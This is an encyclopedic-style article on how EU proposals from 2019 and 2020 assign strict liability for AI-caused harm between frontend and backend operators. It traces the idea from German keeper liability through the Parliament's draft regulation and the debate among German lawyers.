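# Frontend and backend operators in EU proposals on liability for AI

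## From German operator liability to the expert group's two operators (to 2019)

"Frontend operator" and "backend operator" are terms from a European debate about who should pay when an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone or damages their property. The frontend operator is the person who decides on and benefits from the system's use, such as the owner of a self-driving car. The backend operator is the person who continuously defines the system's features and provides essential support, such as the firm that updates the car's software. Experts advising the European Commission, the EU's executive body, introduced the terms in November 2019 and proposed that whichever operator has more control over the risk should be liable without proof of fault. The proposal, which had no legal force, drew on ideas about dangerous machinery that European lawyers had used since the age of steam.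 German law has an especially clear version of these ideas.

### Fault, defect and danger

A person who suffers a loss normally bears it unless the law gives a reason to shift it to someone else. The most common reason is fault. Under fault-based liability, the victim must show that the other person caused the harm intentionally or through lack of due care. Under product liability, which the EU harmonised in a 1985 directive, the producer must pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, however careful its staff were, but the victim must still prove the defect and that it caused the harm. Strict liability requires neither fault nor a defect. Wendehorst, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter written mostly in 2021, would reserve the term for liability based more or less on causation alone, with a few defences such as force majeure.

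Suppose a shop's delivery robot runs over a pedestrian's foot. A fault-based claim fails if the shop chose a suitable robot, maintained it and monitored it. A product liability claim fails if the pedestrian cannot show what was wrong with the robot. If a statute imposes strict liability for robots of that kind, she need only show that the robot ran over her foot.

Legislators have responded to new technologies with strict liability of this sort since the nineteenth century, first for trains and later for motor vehicles, power lines, pipelines and nuclear power, as the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recounted in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). The law permitted these activities although some accidents were bound to happen, and whoever ran them paid for the accidents regardless of fault. Many of these regimes justify liability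 on the grounds that the liable person benefited from the activity and controlled the risk. Economists express the same idea by referring to the cheapest cost avoider (the person who can prevent the harm at least expense) and the person who can insure against it most cheaply. Legislators often cap damages, which reduces the burden on the liable person and makes the risk easier to insure.

### The German keeper

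German lawyers call risk-based strict liability *Gefährdungshaftung*, liability for creating a danger. Its history is usually traced to the Prussian Railway Act of 1838, which made a railway company pay for harm arising from carriage on its line unless it proved that the victim was at fault or that an unavoidable outside event had caused the accident. The dangerous nature of the railway itself did not count as such an event. The present Liability Act (*Haftpflichtgesetz*) keeps strict liability for whoever runs a railway and extends it to the holder of an installation that carries electricity, gas, steam or liquids. The Environmental Liability Act of 1990 adds the holders of listed industrial installations. The statutes use different nouns for the liable person, but lawyers call much of this operator liability, *Betreiberhaftung*.

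For cars, the liable person is the keeper (*Halter*). Under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper must compensate the victim if the operation of a motor vehicle kills or injures someone or damages property. The main defence is force majeure. The Act does not define the keeper. German courts ask who uses the vehicle on their own account, which roughly means bearing the running costs and getting the use of the car. That person must also have the power to decide when and where the car goes. Ownership is only evidence of who the keeper is. Under a typical long-term lease, the leasing company owns the car, but the lessee is the keeper because the lessee pays for fuel and repairs and chooses the journeys. If a thief takes the car, the thief becomes liable in the keeper's place, unless the keeper's carelessness made the theft possible.

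So the German test already combines control and benefit, but it applies narrowly. The expert group found that, among the European systems that impose strict liability for specific dangers, only Austria lets courts extend it by analogy to dangers the statutes leave out. A German court therefore cannot apply the strict liability rules for cars to a new kind of machine just because it seems about as dangerous. In 2019, the Road Traffic Act also excluded motor vehicles unable to exceed 20 kilometres an hour from the keeper's strict liability, which would exclude most robots that share a pavement with pedestrians.

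### How far the German origin is documented

The expert group's 2019 operator closely resembles the German keeper. Control of the risk corresponds to the keeper's power over the car, and benefit corresponds to use on one's own account. But the documents are far from enough to show that the experts took the German rule and made it European.

The expert group cited no German statute, judgment or author in the three footnotes to its findings on operators and the reasons for them. One footnote explains what makes harm "significant", and the other two point to examples elsewhere in the report. An earlier survey of national laws lists § 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act alongside French and British rules on automated vehicles. The experts remarked there that Germany had deliberately left the keeper's liability unchanged when it adapted the Act to automated driving. They attributed the pairing of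 benefit and control to "many regimes of strict liability" and named no country. The concept of the keeper is not unique to Germany either, since Austria's statute on railway and motor vehicle liability also uses it.

The expert group's membership suggests a German connection more strongly than its footnotes do. Of the sixteen members, the official list gives Germany as the country of Georg Borges and Gerald Spindler, Austria as that of Ernst Karner and Bernhard A. Koch, and both countries for Christiane Wendehorst. Wendehorst later wrote that she had developed the division into frontend and backend operator. A notice from her university, the University of Vienna's *JURI recommendations on liability regime for AI adopt concept of 'frontend operator'* (2020), gives the same account and places the work within the expert group. Neither text mentions a German model. Wendehorst's slides *The Commission's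 Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) record that she also co-chaired Germany's Data Ethics Commission in 2018 and 2019. She was therefore part of the German policy debate while the expert group was sitting, but this does not show where the idea came from. A German origin for the two terms is plausible, but nobody involved appears to have claimed one.

### From keeper to operator

The Commission set up the expert group in March 2018 and split it into two formations, one of which dealt with the Product Liability Directive. The other, the New Technologies Formation, consisted mainly of academics. It met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and wrote the report. The Publications Office of the EU lists the report among the EU's official publications, but the Commission disclaimed responsibility for its contents. The formation looked at self-driving cars, drones, smart homes,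 healthcare applications, automated decisions in finance and blockchains, and concluded early on that no single rule would suit all of them.

Self-driving cars called the old arrangement into question. The expert group reasoned that the owner of a conventional vehicle is plainly the right person to hold liable, because the owner benefits from the driving, decides when, where and how to use, maintain and repair the vehicle, and can therefore avoid accidents and buy insurance at the lowest cost. The owner of a self-driving car still decides when to travel and enters the destination, but algorithms supplied by the producer, or by someone acting for the producer, determine the route and speed, and the producer handles maintenance. The experts thought the producer might therefore be a much more appropriate person to hold liable than the owner.

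The expert group discussed at length whether to place strict liability on the producer or on the "owner/user/keeper", and eventually gave up the traditional words. It reasoned that the old concepts do not help with these technologies and that "operator" is more neutral and flexible. Each of the old words ties a person to a particular machine through title, use or possession. A company that rewrites a car's software every month but never touches the car is not its owner, its user or, in the ordinary sense, its keeper. It can be an operator, which means the person who controls the risk connected with running the technology and who benefits from running it.

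Both halves of that definition had to be read broadly to cover a company in the background. The experts treated control as a matter of degree. Merely switching the system on is a low degree of control, though it already exposes other people to the system's risks. Entering a car's destination or giving a robot its next task is a higher degree, since it determines the result. Steps in between each affect some detail of the operation from start to stop. But as systems become more autonomous, the person who starts them controls fewer of these details. Defining and influencing the algorithms, for instance through continuous updates, may then affect the danger more than starting the system does.

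The experts described three ways in which a backend operator benefits from the operation. It may make money from the data that the operation generates. It may charge according to how long, how continuously or how intensively the system runs. Or it may have taken a single payment at the outset, at a price that reflects how much the customer is expected to use the system. Almost any firm that sells a product with long-term software support sets its price with expected use in mind, so the benefit criterion will rarely exclude a backend provider, and the definition is narrowed mainly by the control criterion.

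### Why control decides, and why only one operator pays

A person must have both control and benefit to count as an operator. Where a frontend and a backend operator both qualify, the expert group placed strict liability on the one with more control over the risks of the operation. It left benefit out of this comparison because benefit is often very hard to quantify, and a rule that compared the owner's convenience with the software firm's revenue would make it unclear who was liable.

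Control is not much easier to measure than benefit. It is unclear, for example, how many software updates would outweigh the decision to drive through a crowded town centre at midday. The experts expected that the frontend operator would very often have more control. They also expected cases in which the backend operator keeps so much continuous control that it is more convincing to hold that operator liable, even though individual customers own the devices, because the backend operator is then best placed to control, reduce and insure the risk. They gave no scale for deciding when the backend operator has that much control. A victim who had to work this out in court would need to know how the system divides its tasks between the user and the provider, which is the sort of inquiry that strict liability is supposed to spare victims.

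The expert group wanted only one of the two operators to be liable, although European law commonly makes people who are responsible for the same harm jointly and severally liable. Each then owes the victim the whole sum, and they settle their shares among themselves afterwards. Elsewhere in its report, the group endorsed this approach for firms that cooperate in supplying the parts of one commercial and technological unit. All of those firms would be jointly and severally liable if the victim could show that some part caused the harm in a way that triggers liability, but not which part. In the passage on operators, the experts did not argue separately for choosing one, but they observed that strict liability typically channels claims towards one person, who can then seek recourse, or repayment, from others who contributed to the risk. They also wanted clear rules about who must insure, and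 presumably one liable person with one policy seemed simpler than two liable people with separate policies. A year later, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for both operators.

Under the 2019 scheme, the operator with less control can still be liable for fault. Fault-based liability continues alongside strict liability, and operators would have duties to choose the right system for the task, to monitor it and to maintain it. The same incident can give rise to both kinds of claim. In one of the experts' examples, a retailer keeps its delivery drones flying through a clearly foreseeable storm, and the wind brings one down on a passer-by. The retailer may be strictly liable for the ordinary danger of drones and also liable for carelessly failing to ground them. A backend operator that is also the producer would remain subject to product liability as well.

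### Which machines the rule was for

The expert group proposed strict liability only for technologies that may typically cause significant harm, not for AI in general. Significance depends on both how often harm is likely to occur and how severe it could be. The group said that novelty does not justify strict liability. Its approach rests on the principle of equal treatment, under which people injured by a new machine should be in the same position as those injured by an older machine that is about as dangerous and already subject to strict liability.

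The experts thought that, for the time being, this applied mainly to things that move about in public spaces, such as vehicles and drones. They also had in mind objects above a certain weight and speed, such as delivery or cleaning robots working where they may run into strangers, but gave no figures for either threshold. Smart home appliances would typically be excluded. Stationary surgical and industrial robots might be too, since they endanger only a small circle of people who already have other protection. Patients are covered by their contract with the hospital, and factory workers by compensation schemes for workplace injuries.

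The boundary depends on who is at risk as much as on the machine. In another of the expert group's examples, a robot carrying heavy components around a factory loses its way because its sensors malfunction, leaves the building and hits a passer-by in the street. Existing motor vehicle rules may not apply to such a robot, but the experts wanted the passer-by to have a claim against the factory without proving that anyone there was at fault. They also wanted the new liability to resemble existing strict liability for comparable dangers, including on whether to cap damages and whether to compensate pain and suffering. Strict liability in Europe typically covers physical harm to people and property, so a person who only loses money because of an algorithm's decision would normally have no claim under it.

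### The self-driving car with two operators

The expert group's main example of two operators is a privately owned self-driving car. The owner is the frontend operator, who decides when, where and how often to use the car, and whether for shopping or a business trip. The backend operator is the producer or another service provider, which supplies navigation from the cloud, keeps the map data current, updates the driving software with what it has learned from the whole fleet, and decides what maintenance the car needs and when.

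One company can also be both the frontend and the backend operator. If it runs a fleet of self-driving cars, sells rides instead of cars and provides the backend support itself, it decides both how the cars are used and what features they have, so nobody has to compare degrees of control. A passenger ordering a ride does not change this, because the company still runs the car and earns the fare. The difficulty arises only when a private buyer uses the car and a separate firm provides the software.

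For that situation, the experts wrote, the legislator should ideally define in advance which operator is liable in which circumstances, and settle insurance and related matters at the same time, rather than leave the comparison to judges after each accident. For cars that drive themselves without human help, either under certain conditions (automation level 4) or everywhere (level 5), they suggested that the law could place liability on the provider who runs the system and enters the car in the national register. That provider would take out the insurance and could recover the premiums through its fees. If several companies shared the backend work, one would have to be designated as the responsible operator for each car.

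This advice resolves most of the worry about measuring control, since a victim could identify the liable company from a register. The legislator would consider who has more control when naming the liable operator for each type of machine, so courts would no longer have to decide this in individual cases. The uncertainty remains fully where there is no list of liable operators, or where a new device appears before the legislator has dealt with it.

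The experts believed that most member states could implement their recommendations largely by extending existing strict liability schemes, though the defences in those schemes would need to be reconsidered. Some national traffic laws presuppose a driver, or excuse the liable person if the accident was unavoidable. In a fully self-driving car, the person in the front seat is more like a passenger, and it makes little sense to ask whether a driver could have avoided the collision.

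### The producer as the better target

A serious objection to operator liability is that the producer should be liable instead. The expert group itself set out the argument. Human error used to cause the vast majority of road accidents, but in future most will come from malfunctioning technology, though not necessarily technology in the car itself. The producer will then be best placed to control the risk and able to prevent accidents at the lowest cost. Holding the owner strictly liable would burden someone who can do little about the cause.

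The experts replied that the owner, user or keeper still decides when, where and for what purpose to use the technology, and benefits directly from it. They added that if producers were strictly liable for the operation of their products, they would pass the cost of insurance on to the owners through the price anyway.

The first reply is somewhat persuasive, because a producer can make each kilometre safer but does not decide how far or where a particular car travels. The point about prices is weaker. If owners pay for the insurance either way, moving the liability would not save them much money, but that is no reason to spare the producer. The experts relied on the same mechanism when they suggested that a backend provider could insure self-driving cars and pass the premiums on to its customers.

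The expert group's more substantial answer to the objection is its definition of the operator. A producer that keeps updating and steering its cars after the sale is a backend operator, and it bears the strict liability if it has more control than the owner. A producer that sells a machine and has no further involvement with it is liable only for defects. The group therefore partly accepted the objection, but it tied the extra liability to continuing control rather than to manufacture. It also wanted to toughen product liability. Producers would be liable for defects that appear after the sale for as long as they control the updates, and they could no longer argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product came onto the market. Where proving a defect would be disproportionately difficult or expensive, the producer would have to prove that there was none.

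An owner who has paid a victim under strict liability could therefore recover some or all of the cost from the producer if a defect caused the accident. In countries with strict liability for cars, the motor insurer often brings this claim. The experts admitted that such claims would not be easy. If the software is opaque, the insurer may find it as hard to explain the accident as an injured pedestrian would.

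## The European Parliament's draft regulation of October 2020

On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation that would make both the frontend and the backend operator liable for the same accident. It made the request in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution with a draft regulation attached. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a database of the Parliament's files.

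Despite the large majority, the resolution was not a law. Normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament ask for a proposal. The Commission may decline if it gives reasons. Even if the Commission had copied the draft word for word, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, would still have had to adopt it.

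### From "deployer" to two operators

The first draft, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020), made only one person liable, whom it called the "deployer" rather than the "operator". Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wrote it as rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report. In May 2020, he proposed strict liability for the deployer of a high-risk AI system. The draft defined the deployer as the person who decides on the system's use, controls the associated risk and benefits from the operation. Voss compared this person to the owner of a car or a pet.

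Voss deliberately left out the expert group's other operator, the backend operator. He repeated its 2019 description almost word for word, but said that the regulation should not apply to it and counted it as a "producer" instead. A firm that updated a car's software would therefore have been liable only under product liability law, which requires a defect. The later change of noun would hardly have been noticeable in German, because Voss's factsheet on the draft, *Rechtslücke* ("legal gap"), already called the liable person the *Betreiber*, the usual German word for an operator.

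Two other German members, negotiating for their political groups, tried to include the backend operator. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens proposed replacing "deployer" with "operator" throughout and defining the operator as "including the frontend and the backend operator", as Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey Lagodinsky related to 2020/2014(INL)* shows. He apparently also wanted to let frontend operators escape liability by proving they were not at fault, although his amendment as worded has them prove that they were.

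Evelyne Gebhardt, a Social Democrat, proposed a different scheme. Her amendments, collected in Parltrack's *Activities of Evelyne Gebhardt related to 2020/2014(INL)*, defined the two operators separately and made them liable in sequence. The victim would first claim against the frontend operator, who would be liable only for fault and would be presumed diligent if it had installed every update. If nobody could establish fault, the backend operator would be strictly liable, because it held "the actual control over the risks of the operation". Gebhardt would have applied this to all AI systems, arguing that once someone has been hurt, it no longer matters whether a regulator classed the system as high-risk or low-risk.

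The committee approved compromise amendments before adopting its report, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence*. The final text reads like a compromise, keeping Voss's division between high-risk and other systems, using Lagodinsky's single word for both operators, and defining each type of operator separately, as Gebhardt's amendments did.

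This history may also explain why the Parliament abandoned the 2019 rule that only the operator with more control is strictly liable. Voss had already made multiple deployers jointly and severally liable, probably thinking of people who use a system together. Once the backend operator counted as an operator, that rule applied to it too. The resolution gives no reason for this departure from the expert group's rule. The Transport Committee had considered saying that an operator with more control than the owner or user should be liable, which is closer to the 2019 rule, but the final text does not contain this wording.

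### Who counts as an operator

The expert group's definition required every operator to both have control and benefit. Article 3 of the Parliament's draft requires only the frontend operator to benefit. It defines that operator as anyone who exercises "a degree of control" over a risk connected with the system's operation and functioning and who benefits from its operation. Only a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the articles, still describes this person as the one who primarily decides on the system's use.

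The backend operator is anyone who continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential backend support for it, "and therefore also exercises a degree of control". Because of the word "therefore", a victim who shows that a firm does these things should not have to prove separately that it controlled the risk.

Dropping the benefit requirement makes little difference to commercial firms, but it could matter to a charity that maintains free navigation software for delivery robots and earns nothing from their use. The Parliament's definition is narrower in that it requires the backend operator to supply data as well as support. A firm that sends out updates but no data could argue that it falls outside it.

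The low threshold for control causes more trouble. Article 3 defines control as any action of an operator that influences the system's operation and thus the risk to third parties, including by determining "the input, output or results". A passenger who types a destination into a driverless taxi determines an input and benefits from the ride. Read literally, the definition makes the passenger a frontend operator. The Parliament can hardly have intended this, but the recital saying that users are liable under the regulation only if they are also operators does not resolve the problem, because whether a user is an operator depends on the same definition.

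The expert group also understood control broadly, but under its rule an operator with slight control would normally not be liable if another operator had more. Under the Parliament's draft, victims did not have to show which operator had more control. The draft therefore needed a more precise definition of an operator than the expert group's, but its definition was less precise.

### Joint liability first, control afterwards

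Article 11 makes all operators of a system jointly and severally liable. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car could claim her whole loss from either the owner or the software firm, without having to establish which of them had more control. The degrees of control matter only afterwards, when Article 12 allows an operator who has paid the victim in full to recover part of the money from the others, in proportion to the control each had over the risk. Voss's draft would have divided the cost equally unless something else determined the shares. If one operator cannot pay its share, the others bear the shortfall.

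This is a clear improvement on the 2019 rule for the pedestrian, at least where no legislator has named the liable operator in advance, because she no longer risks suing the wrong one. The difficult inquiry into software updates, route choices and maintenance still has to take place, but between businesses and insurers, who have better access to the evidence. The owner is worse off. The Parliament expected the operator to be "in many cases the first visible contact point" for the victim, and the victim can trace an owner by number plate more easily than she can trace a software supplier. An owner with very little control may therefore have to pay the full compensation first and sue the other operators afterwards.

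### Strict liability, presumed fault and an empty list

Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, with force majeure as the general defence. They could not escape liability by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. The victim's conduct could reduce the claim, and would defeat it if the victim alone was to blame. "High risk" means a significant potential for an autonomous system to cause harm in a way that is random and "goes beyond what can reasonably be expected".

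For all other systems, Article 8 provides for fault-based liability but presumes the operator's fault. An operator could rebut the presumption by proving either that the system started without its knowledge despite all reasonable precautions, or that the operator had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. If a hacker caused the harm and could not be found or had no money, the operator would have to pay.

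The choice between the two regimes depends on an annex meant to list every high-risk system. Voss's annex had five entries: drones, vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and autonomous devices for cleaning public places. Lagodinsky and Gebhardt both proposed deleting it. The Parliament left the list blank in the text it adopted, so the regulation would not have made anyone strictly liable until the list had entries. The Commission was to review the list at least every six months and could add or remove entries.

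In paragraph 21 of the resolution, the Parliament suggested one exception to the list: a system the Commission had not yet assessed should still be subject to strict liability if it had repeatedly caused serious harm. If the Commission then listed the system, the listing should apply retroactively from the first proven incident. No article of the draft regulation puts this into effect.

The frontend operator of a high-risk system would also have to insure the system's operation, and the backend operator would have to insure its services through a business or product liability policy. Both policies would have to match the regulation's limits on compensation. Two insurers would therefore cover the same accident and could dispute how much control each operator had.

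Compensation is limited to EUR 2 million for death or injury and EUR 1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm that leads to a verifiable economic loss. Voss had proposed EUR 10 million for death or injury and EUR 2 million for property, in each case as a total for all the victims of one operation. The Parliament reworded the limits to refer to "an affected person", which suggests a separate limit for each victim. But it kept Voss's rule that if the combined claims from one operation exceed the "maximum total amounts", every victim's compensation is reduced proportionately. These provisions conflict. If three people each lose less than EUR 2 million but together lose more, the first provision seems to entitle them to full compensation and the second only to a share of EUR 2 million.

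### Three injured pedestrians

This invented example applies the proportionate reduction literally and assumes that the Commission has put self-driving cars on the list. A privately owned car injures three pedestrians on one journey, and they lose EUR 1.2 million, EUR 1.2 million and EUR 0.6 million. Their losses total EUR 3 million, but the limit is EUR 2 million, so each receives two thirds of their loss, which is EUR 0.8 million, EUR 0.8 million and EUR 0.4 million respectively.

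The pedestrians sue the owner, who is the frontend operator, and the owner or the owner's insurer pays the full EUR 2 million. The owner then sues the software firm, which is the backend operator. If the court finds that the owner had 20% of the control and the firm 80%, the owner recovers EUR 1.6 million and bears the remaining EUR 0.4 million. These percentages are assumptions, because the regulation has no formula for calculating them.

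The table shows how the result changes if the firm is insolvent, if it also produced the car, or if the 2019 rule applies. Amounts are in EUR million.

| Case | Pedestrians receive | Owner finally bears | Software firm finally bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's draft, 20% and 80% control | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| The firm is insolvent and its insurance does not pay | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| The firm is also the producer, and nobody can prove a defect | 2.0 | 2.0 (on a broad reading of the exception) | 0 |
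| 2019 rule, with no cap on damages | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

One operator's insolvency does not affect the pedestrians, because the owner bears the EUR 1.6 million loss instead. Protecting victims in this way is the main purpose of joint and several liability. The operators' separate insurance duties are meant to make such losses rare, and they are easier to justify as protection for the other operator than for the victim.

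Under the 2019 rule, only the software firm would be strictly liable, because it has 80% of the control. The pedestrians would receive the whole EUR 3 million in a country with no cap on liability for comparable dangers, and possibly less elsewhere. But if they sued the owner and the court then found that the firm had 80% of the control, their strict liability claim would fail.

The case of the producer is less straightforward, since the result depends on how one reads half a sentence in Article 3.

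### The exception for producers

Article 3 defines "operator" to include the backend operator only "as long as the latter's liability is not already covered" by the 1985 Product Liability Directive. On a broad reading, a backend operator that is also the producer is never an operator under the regulation. The owner in the example then has no co-operator to recover from. Article 12 preserves the owner's claim against the producer of a defective system, but nobody can prove a defect here, so the owner pays the full EUR 2 million despite having only a fifth of the control.

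On a narrow reading, the directive "covers" the firm's liability only where it makes the firm liable. If no defect can be proved, the directive does not make the firm liable, so the firm remains an operator and owes the owner EUR 1.6 million. This reading is fairer to the owner. It also fits Article 2, which leaves product liability claims unaffected and so implies that the two kinds of liability can coexist. However, the broad reading has more support in the text, because a recital and Article 11 both say that the directive "should apply" to a backend operator that qualifies as a producer, and neither requires a defect.

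If the broad reading is right, the exception removes much of what the Parliament gained by including backend operators. A manufacturer that updates its own cars every month would escape strict liability as an operator, while an independent firm doing the same work would not. In 2019, however, the expert group wanted a backend operator that was also the producer to face both kinds of liability.

Paragraph 8 of the resolution would have widened the exception further. In it, the Parliament asked for the directive to be revised so that "producer" included developers, programmers, service providers and backend operators. If the EU had adopted both proposals and linked the regulation to the revised directive, every backend operator would have been a producer and, on the broad reading, none would have counted as an operator. Gebhardt had pointed out in May that a backend operator need not be the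 producer, and used this to argue for a separate liability regime. The Parliament adopted her distinction but also largely followed Voss, who wanted to treat backend operators as producers.

The exception makes most sense as a stopgap. The 1985 directive dealt with movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software supplied without a physical object. A firm that only provided cloud navigation might not have been liable under it. Operator liability would have covered such firms until the EU revised the directive, which it did in 2024. The Parliament said that the two laws needed close coordination, but not that the backend operator was meant to be a temporary category.

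Article 11 adds three rules on which law takes priority:

- If a frontend operator is also the producer, the regulation prevails over the directive.
- If the backend operator is also a producer, the directive should apply to it.
- If there is only one operator and it is also the producer, the regulation prevails.

A company might build driverless taxis, run the fleet and update the software. As a producer and frontend operator it falls under the regulation, but as a producer and backend operator it falls under the directive. If it is the only operator, the rule for a single operator resolves the conflict and the regulation applies. If an independent firm supplies essential map data and support, there are two operators, so that rule no longer applies and the rules for frontend and backend operators contradict each other.

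The regulation spares victims from proving a defect but caps their compensation at EUR 2 million. The directive requires them to prove a defect, but countries that cap a producer's total liability for identical items with the same defect may not set the cap below EUR 70 million. If "prevails" means that the regulation displaces the product liability claim, a seriously injured person who can prove a defect is worse off. Lagodinsky had proposed that the regulation should prevail only where it protected victims at least as well as the directive, but the Parliament did not include that condition.

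### Objections to having two operators

Critics of the 2019 report objected that operator liability adds defendants without removing any. After a crash involving a self-driving car, the victim might face the producer, a backend service provider, the owner and perhaps a driver, and sorting out their responsibilities would make litigation more expensive. The critics wanted victims to have a single, clearly identified party to claim against. They accepted that joint and several liability would make the victim's claim easier and encourage firms to agree in advance on how to divide the cost. But they expected victims to sue the weaker party, such as the car's owner, who might lack the money or the incentive to pursue anyone else afterwards.

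The best reply is that under the Parliament's draft the victim can claim against one operator and ignore the rest. The owner would also have compulsory insurance, and Article 12 passes the victim's claims against others to the insurer once it has paid. An insurer that handles thousands of accidents has the money and the incentive to pursue a software firm. This largely answers the worry about the weaker party, although the second lawsuit still costs money and motorists would presumably pay for it through their premiums. It also does not help an owner whose claim fails because of the exception for producers.

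The Legal Affairs Committee had received similar advice before the vote. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020), a study that the committee had requested, recommended separate rules for separate technologies, with strict liability for the party best able to control and manage the risk. This is closer to the expert group's proposal to hold one operator liable than to the Parliament's proposal to hold all of them liable. The Parliament's general rule would already be in place when a new kind of machine appeared, whereas separate rules for drones, cars and cleaning robots would each need their own legislation. This advantage is limited because strict liability would still depend on someone adding the machine to the list.

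Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, argue that a frontend operator's liability must reflect its degree of control, which varies with the level of automation and can only be settled sector by sector. The Parliament's draft instead treats the owner of a car that occasionally needs human help the same as the owner of one that never does, as long as both cars are on the list. Defenders of the draft could answer that recourse corrects for this, since an owner with 5% of the control ends up bearing 5% of the cost. That answer is reasonable if the software firm is solvent, counts as an operator and cannot drag out the dispute over percentages for years.

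## The debate among German and Austrian lawyers (from 2020)

German lawyers debated whether to hold owners, software firms or producers liable at the Deutscher Juristentag, a congress on law reform. Its 73rd meeting took place in Bonn from 21 to 23 September 2022, with about 1,500 participants according to Koster (2022) in the journal *Betriebs-Berater*. The civil law section asked whether decisions by digital autonomous systems call for new rules on responsibility and liability. An expert writes an opinion on each such question in advance, usually three speakers respond to it, and the section votes after an open debate. *Der djb beim 73. Deutschen Juristentag vom 21.–23. September 2022 in Bonn* (2022), an account from the German Women Lawyers' Association, describes the resolutions as only recommendations to legislators.

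The law professor Herbert Zech, Steinmeyer and colleagues wrote the expert opinions for the congress's sections. Zech's 112-page opinion on civil law came out in 2020, two years before the congress met. He added a supplement in 2022, after the European Parliament had adopted its draft regulation. He also published two shorter works in 2020, one on liability and one on the technology.

### Strict liability when nobody knows the risk

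In *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*, Zech starts from the premise that nobody yet knows much about the risks of systems that learn, and that the state knows less than the firms that develop and use them. Zech argues that strict liability suits this situation because it lets the state influence a technology without first working out how dangerous it is.

Fault-based liability requires more knowledge, because a court can set the right standard of care only if it understands the risk. With hindsight, the court may also overestimate how easy the danger was to foresee. When everyone has been careful, the victim bears the loss, which in theory encourages people to protect themselves. Zech points out that this incentive fails if people do not understand the new machines or cannot avoid them in daily life. Fault-based liability then promotes technology at the victims' expense, as it may have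 done in early industrialisation.

Strict liability leaves a firm to decide whether an activity is worth its risk. Suppose a firm earns EUR 30,000 a year from a delivery robot that causes an average of EUR 40,000 of harm a year, even though the firm takes every precaution a court would demand. Under fault-based liability, the firm pays for none of the harm and keeps the robot running. Under strict liability, it would lose EUR 10,000 a year and would stop. It would also have a reason to develop a safer robot. If a new sensor halved the harm and cost EUR 5,000 a year, the firm would make EUR 5,000 a year and could start again. Fault-based liability gives it less reason to develop the sensor, because a court could hardly blame it for not using one that did not exist. Zech's case for strict liability rests mainly on these two effects, on how much a firm uses a technology and on whether it improves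 it.

Some legal economists object that strict liability cannot influence a firm's behaviour if the firm does not know the risk either. Zech replies that ignorance is a matter of degree. A firm that launches a new kind of robot at least knows that it may be creating new dangers, and it is better placed than a judge or a pedestrian to decide whether to go ahead. This argument is persuasive for a robotics company but much less so for a private person who buys a self-driving car. Zech himself distinguishes professional operators, who understand the risks, from those who do not. He adds that contracts between users and producers can pass the incentive to improve the technology back to the producer. A hospital that buys surgical robots can probably negotiate such a contract, but a consumer who accepts a carmaker's standard terms cannot.

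The other main objection is that strict liability will deter innovation. Zech answers that strict liability forbids nothing, whereas a regulator that does not understand a risk might have to ban the technology. He would define the conditions of liability clearly and cap the damages so that firms could calculate and insure the risk. He would also require insurance or other financial security, since otherwise a firm could run dangerous machines through a company with too little money to pay its victims.

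### Trainers, updates and networks

In his 2020 essay, Zech distinguishes a producer side, which develops and makes the system, from a user side. The user side consists of operators, who control the system's use as a whole, and mere users. With a self-driving car, the keeper is the operator and the driver is a mere user. Zech does not divide operators into frontend and backend.

Learning systems complicate this division because their behaviour depends partly on training. *Risiken digitaler Systeme* (Zech 2020), a longer version of the opinion's technical chapter, treats the programmer and the trainer separately. The programmer determines how far the system can learn and sets limits on its behaviour. The trainer influences the result through the learning method, the source of the data and the point at which learning stops. The producer or the operator may train the system. An operator who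 does so has more control over the risk than the operator of a conventional program.

The essay on liability has no separate category for a firm that updates a system after the sale. By Zech's logic, a firm that rewrites the code acts as a programmer, and one that feeds the system new data acts as a trainer. In both cases, the firm's influence on the system's behaviour is what counts. The expert group used the same reasoning to bring software firms into operator liability, but Zech's categories also cover a hospital that retrains a robot on its own patients. Under the Parliament's definitions, that hospital would be a frontend operator that also does some of the backend operator's work.

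Networks raise a different problem, because a self-driving car may crash after another vehicle or an online platform sends it wrong data. The victim can identify the car that hit her, and through it the producer and the operator, but she may never find out where the data came from. Zech warns that if only the operator of the identifiable machine is strictly liable, whoever supplied the data has little reason to be careful. This is a good argument for including the backend operator, who is often such a supplier. But the Parliament's definition does not cover every supplier, because a stranger's car that transmits one false reading does not continuously define anyone else's system.

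For the long term, Zech suggested considering public insurance for "AI accidents" in place of liability, modelled on Germany's statutory insurance for accidents at work. A victim would only have to show that a system of an insured kind caused the harm, without identifying the person responsible. Contributions could come from those whose knowledge gives them influence over the risk, typically producers and professional operators, and would depend on the risk class of their systems, with surcharges for misconduct. The insurer could reclaim money from those who broke their duties. Zech saw this as something to discuss for a world in which nobody can avoid digital systems. In the medium term he suggested strict liability for certain clearly defined systems, and in the short term he left the courts to adapt duties of care and the burden of proof.

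In the essay, Zech does not say outright whom the medium-term rule should make strictly liable, but he compares the insurance contributions of producers and professional operators with strict liability for the same people, which suggests he meant both. He therefore comes close to merging the backend operator with the producer, but he would make that producer liable even without a defect. His list leaves out private owners, whom the Parliament wanted to make liable as frontend operators.

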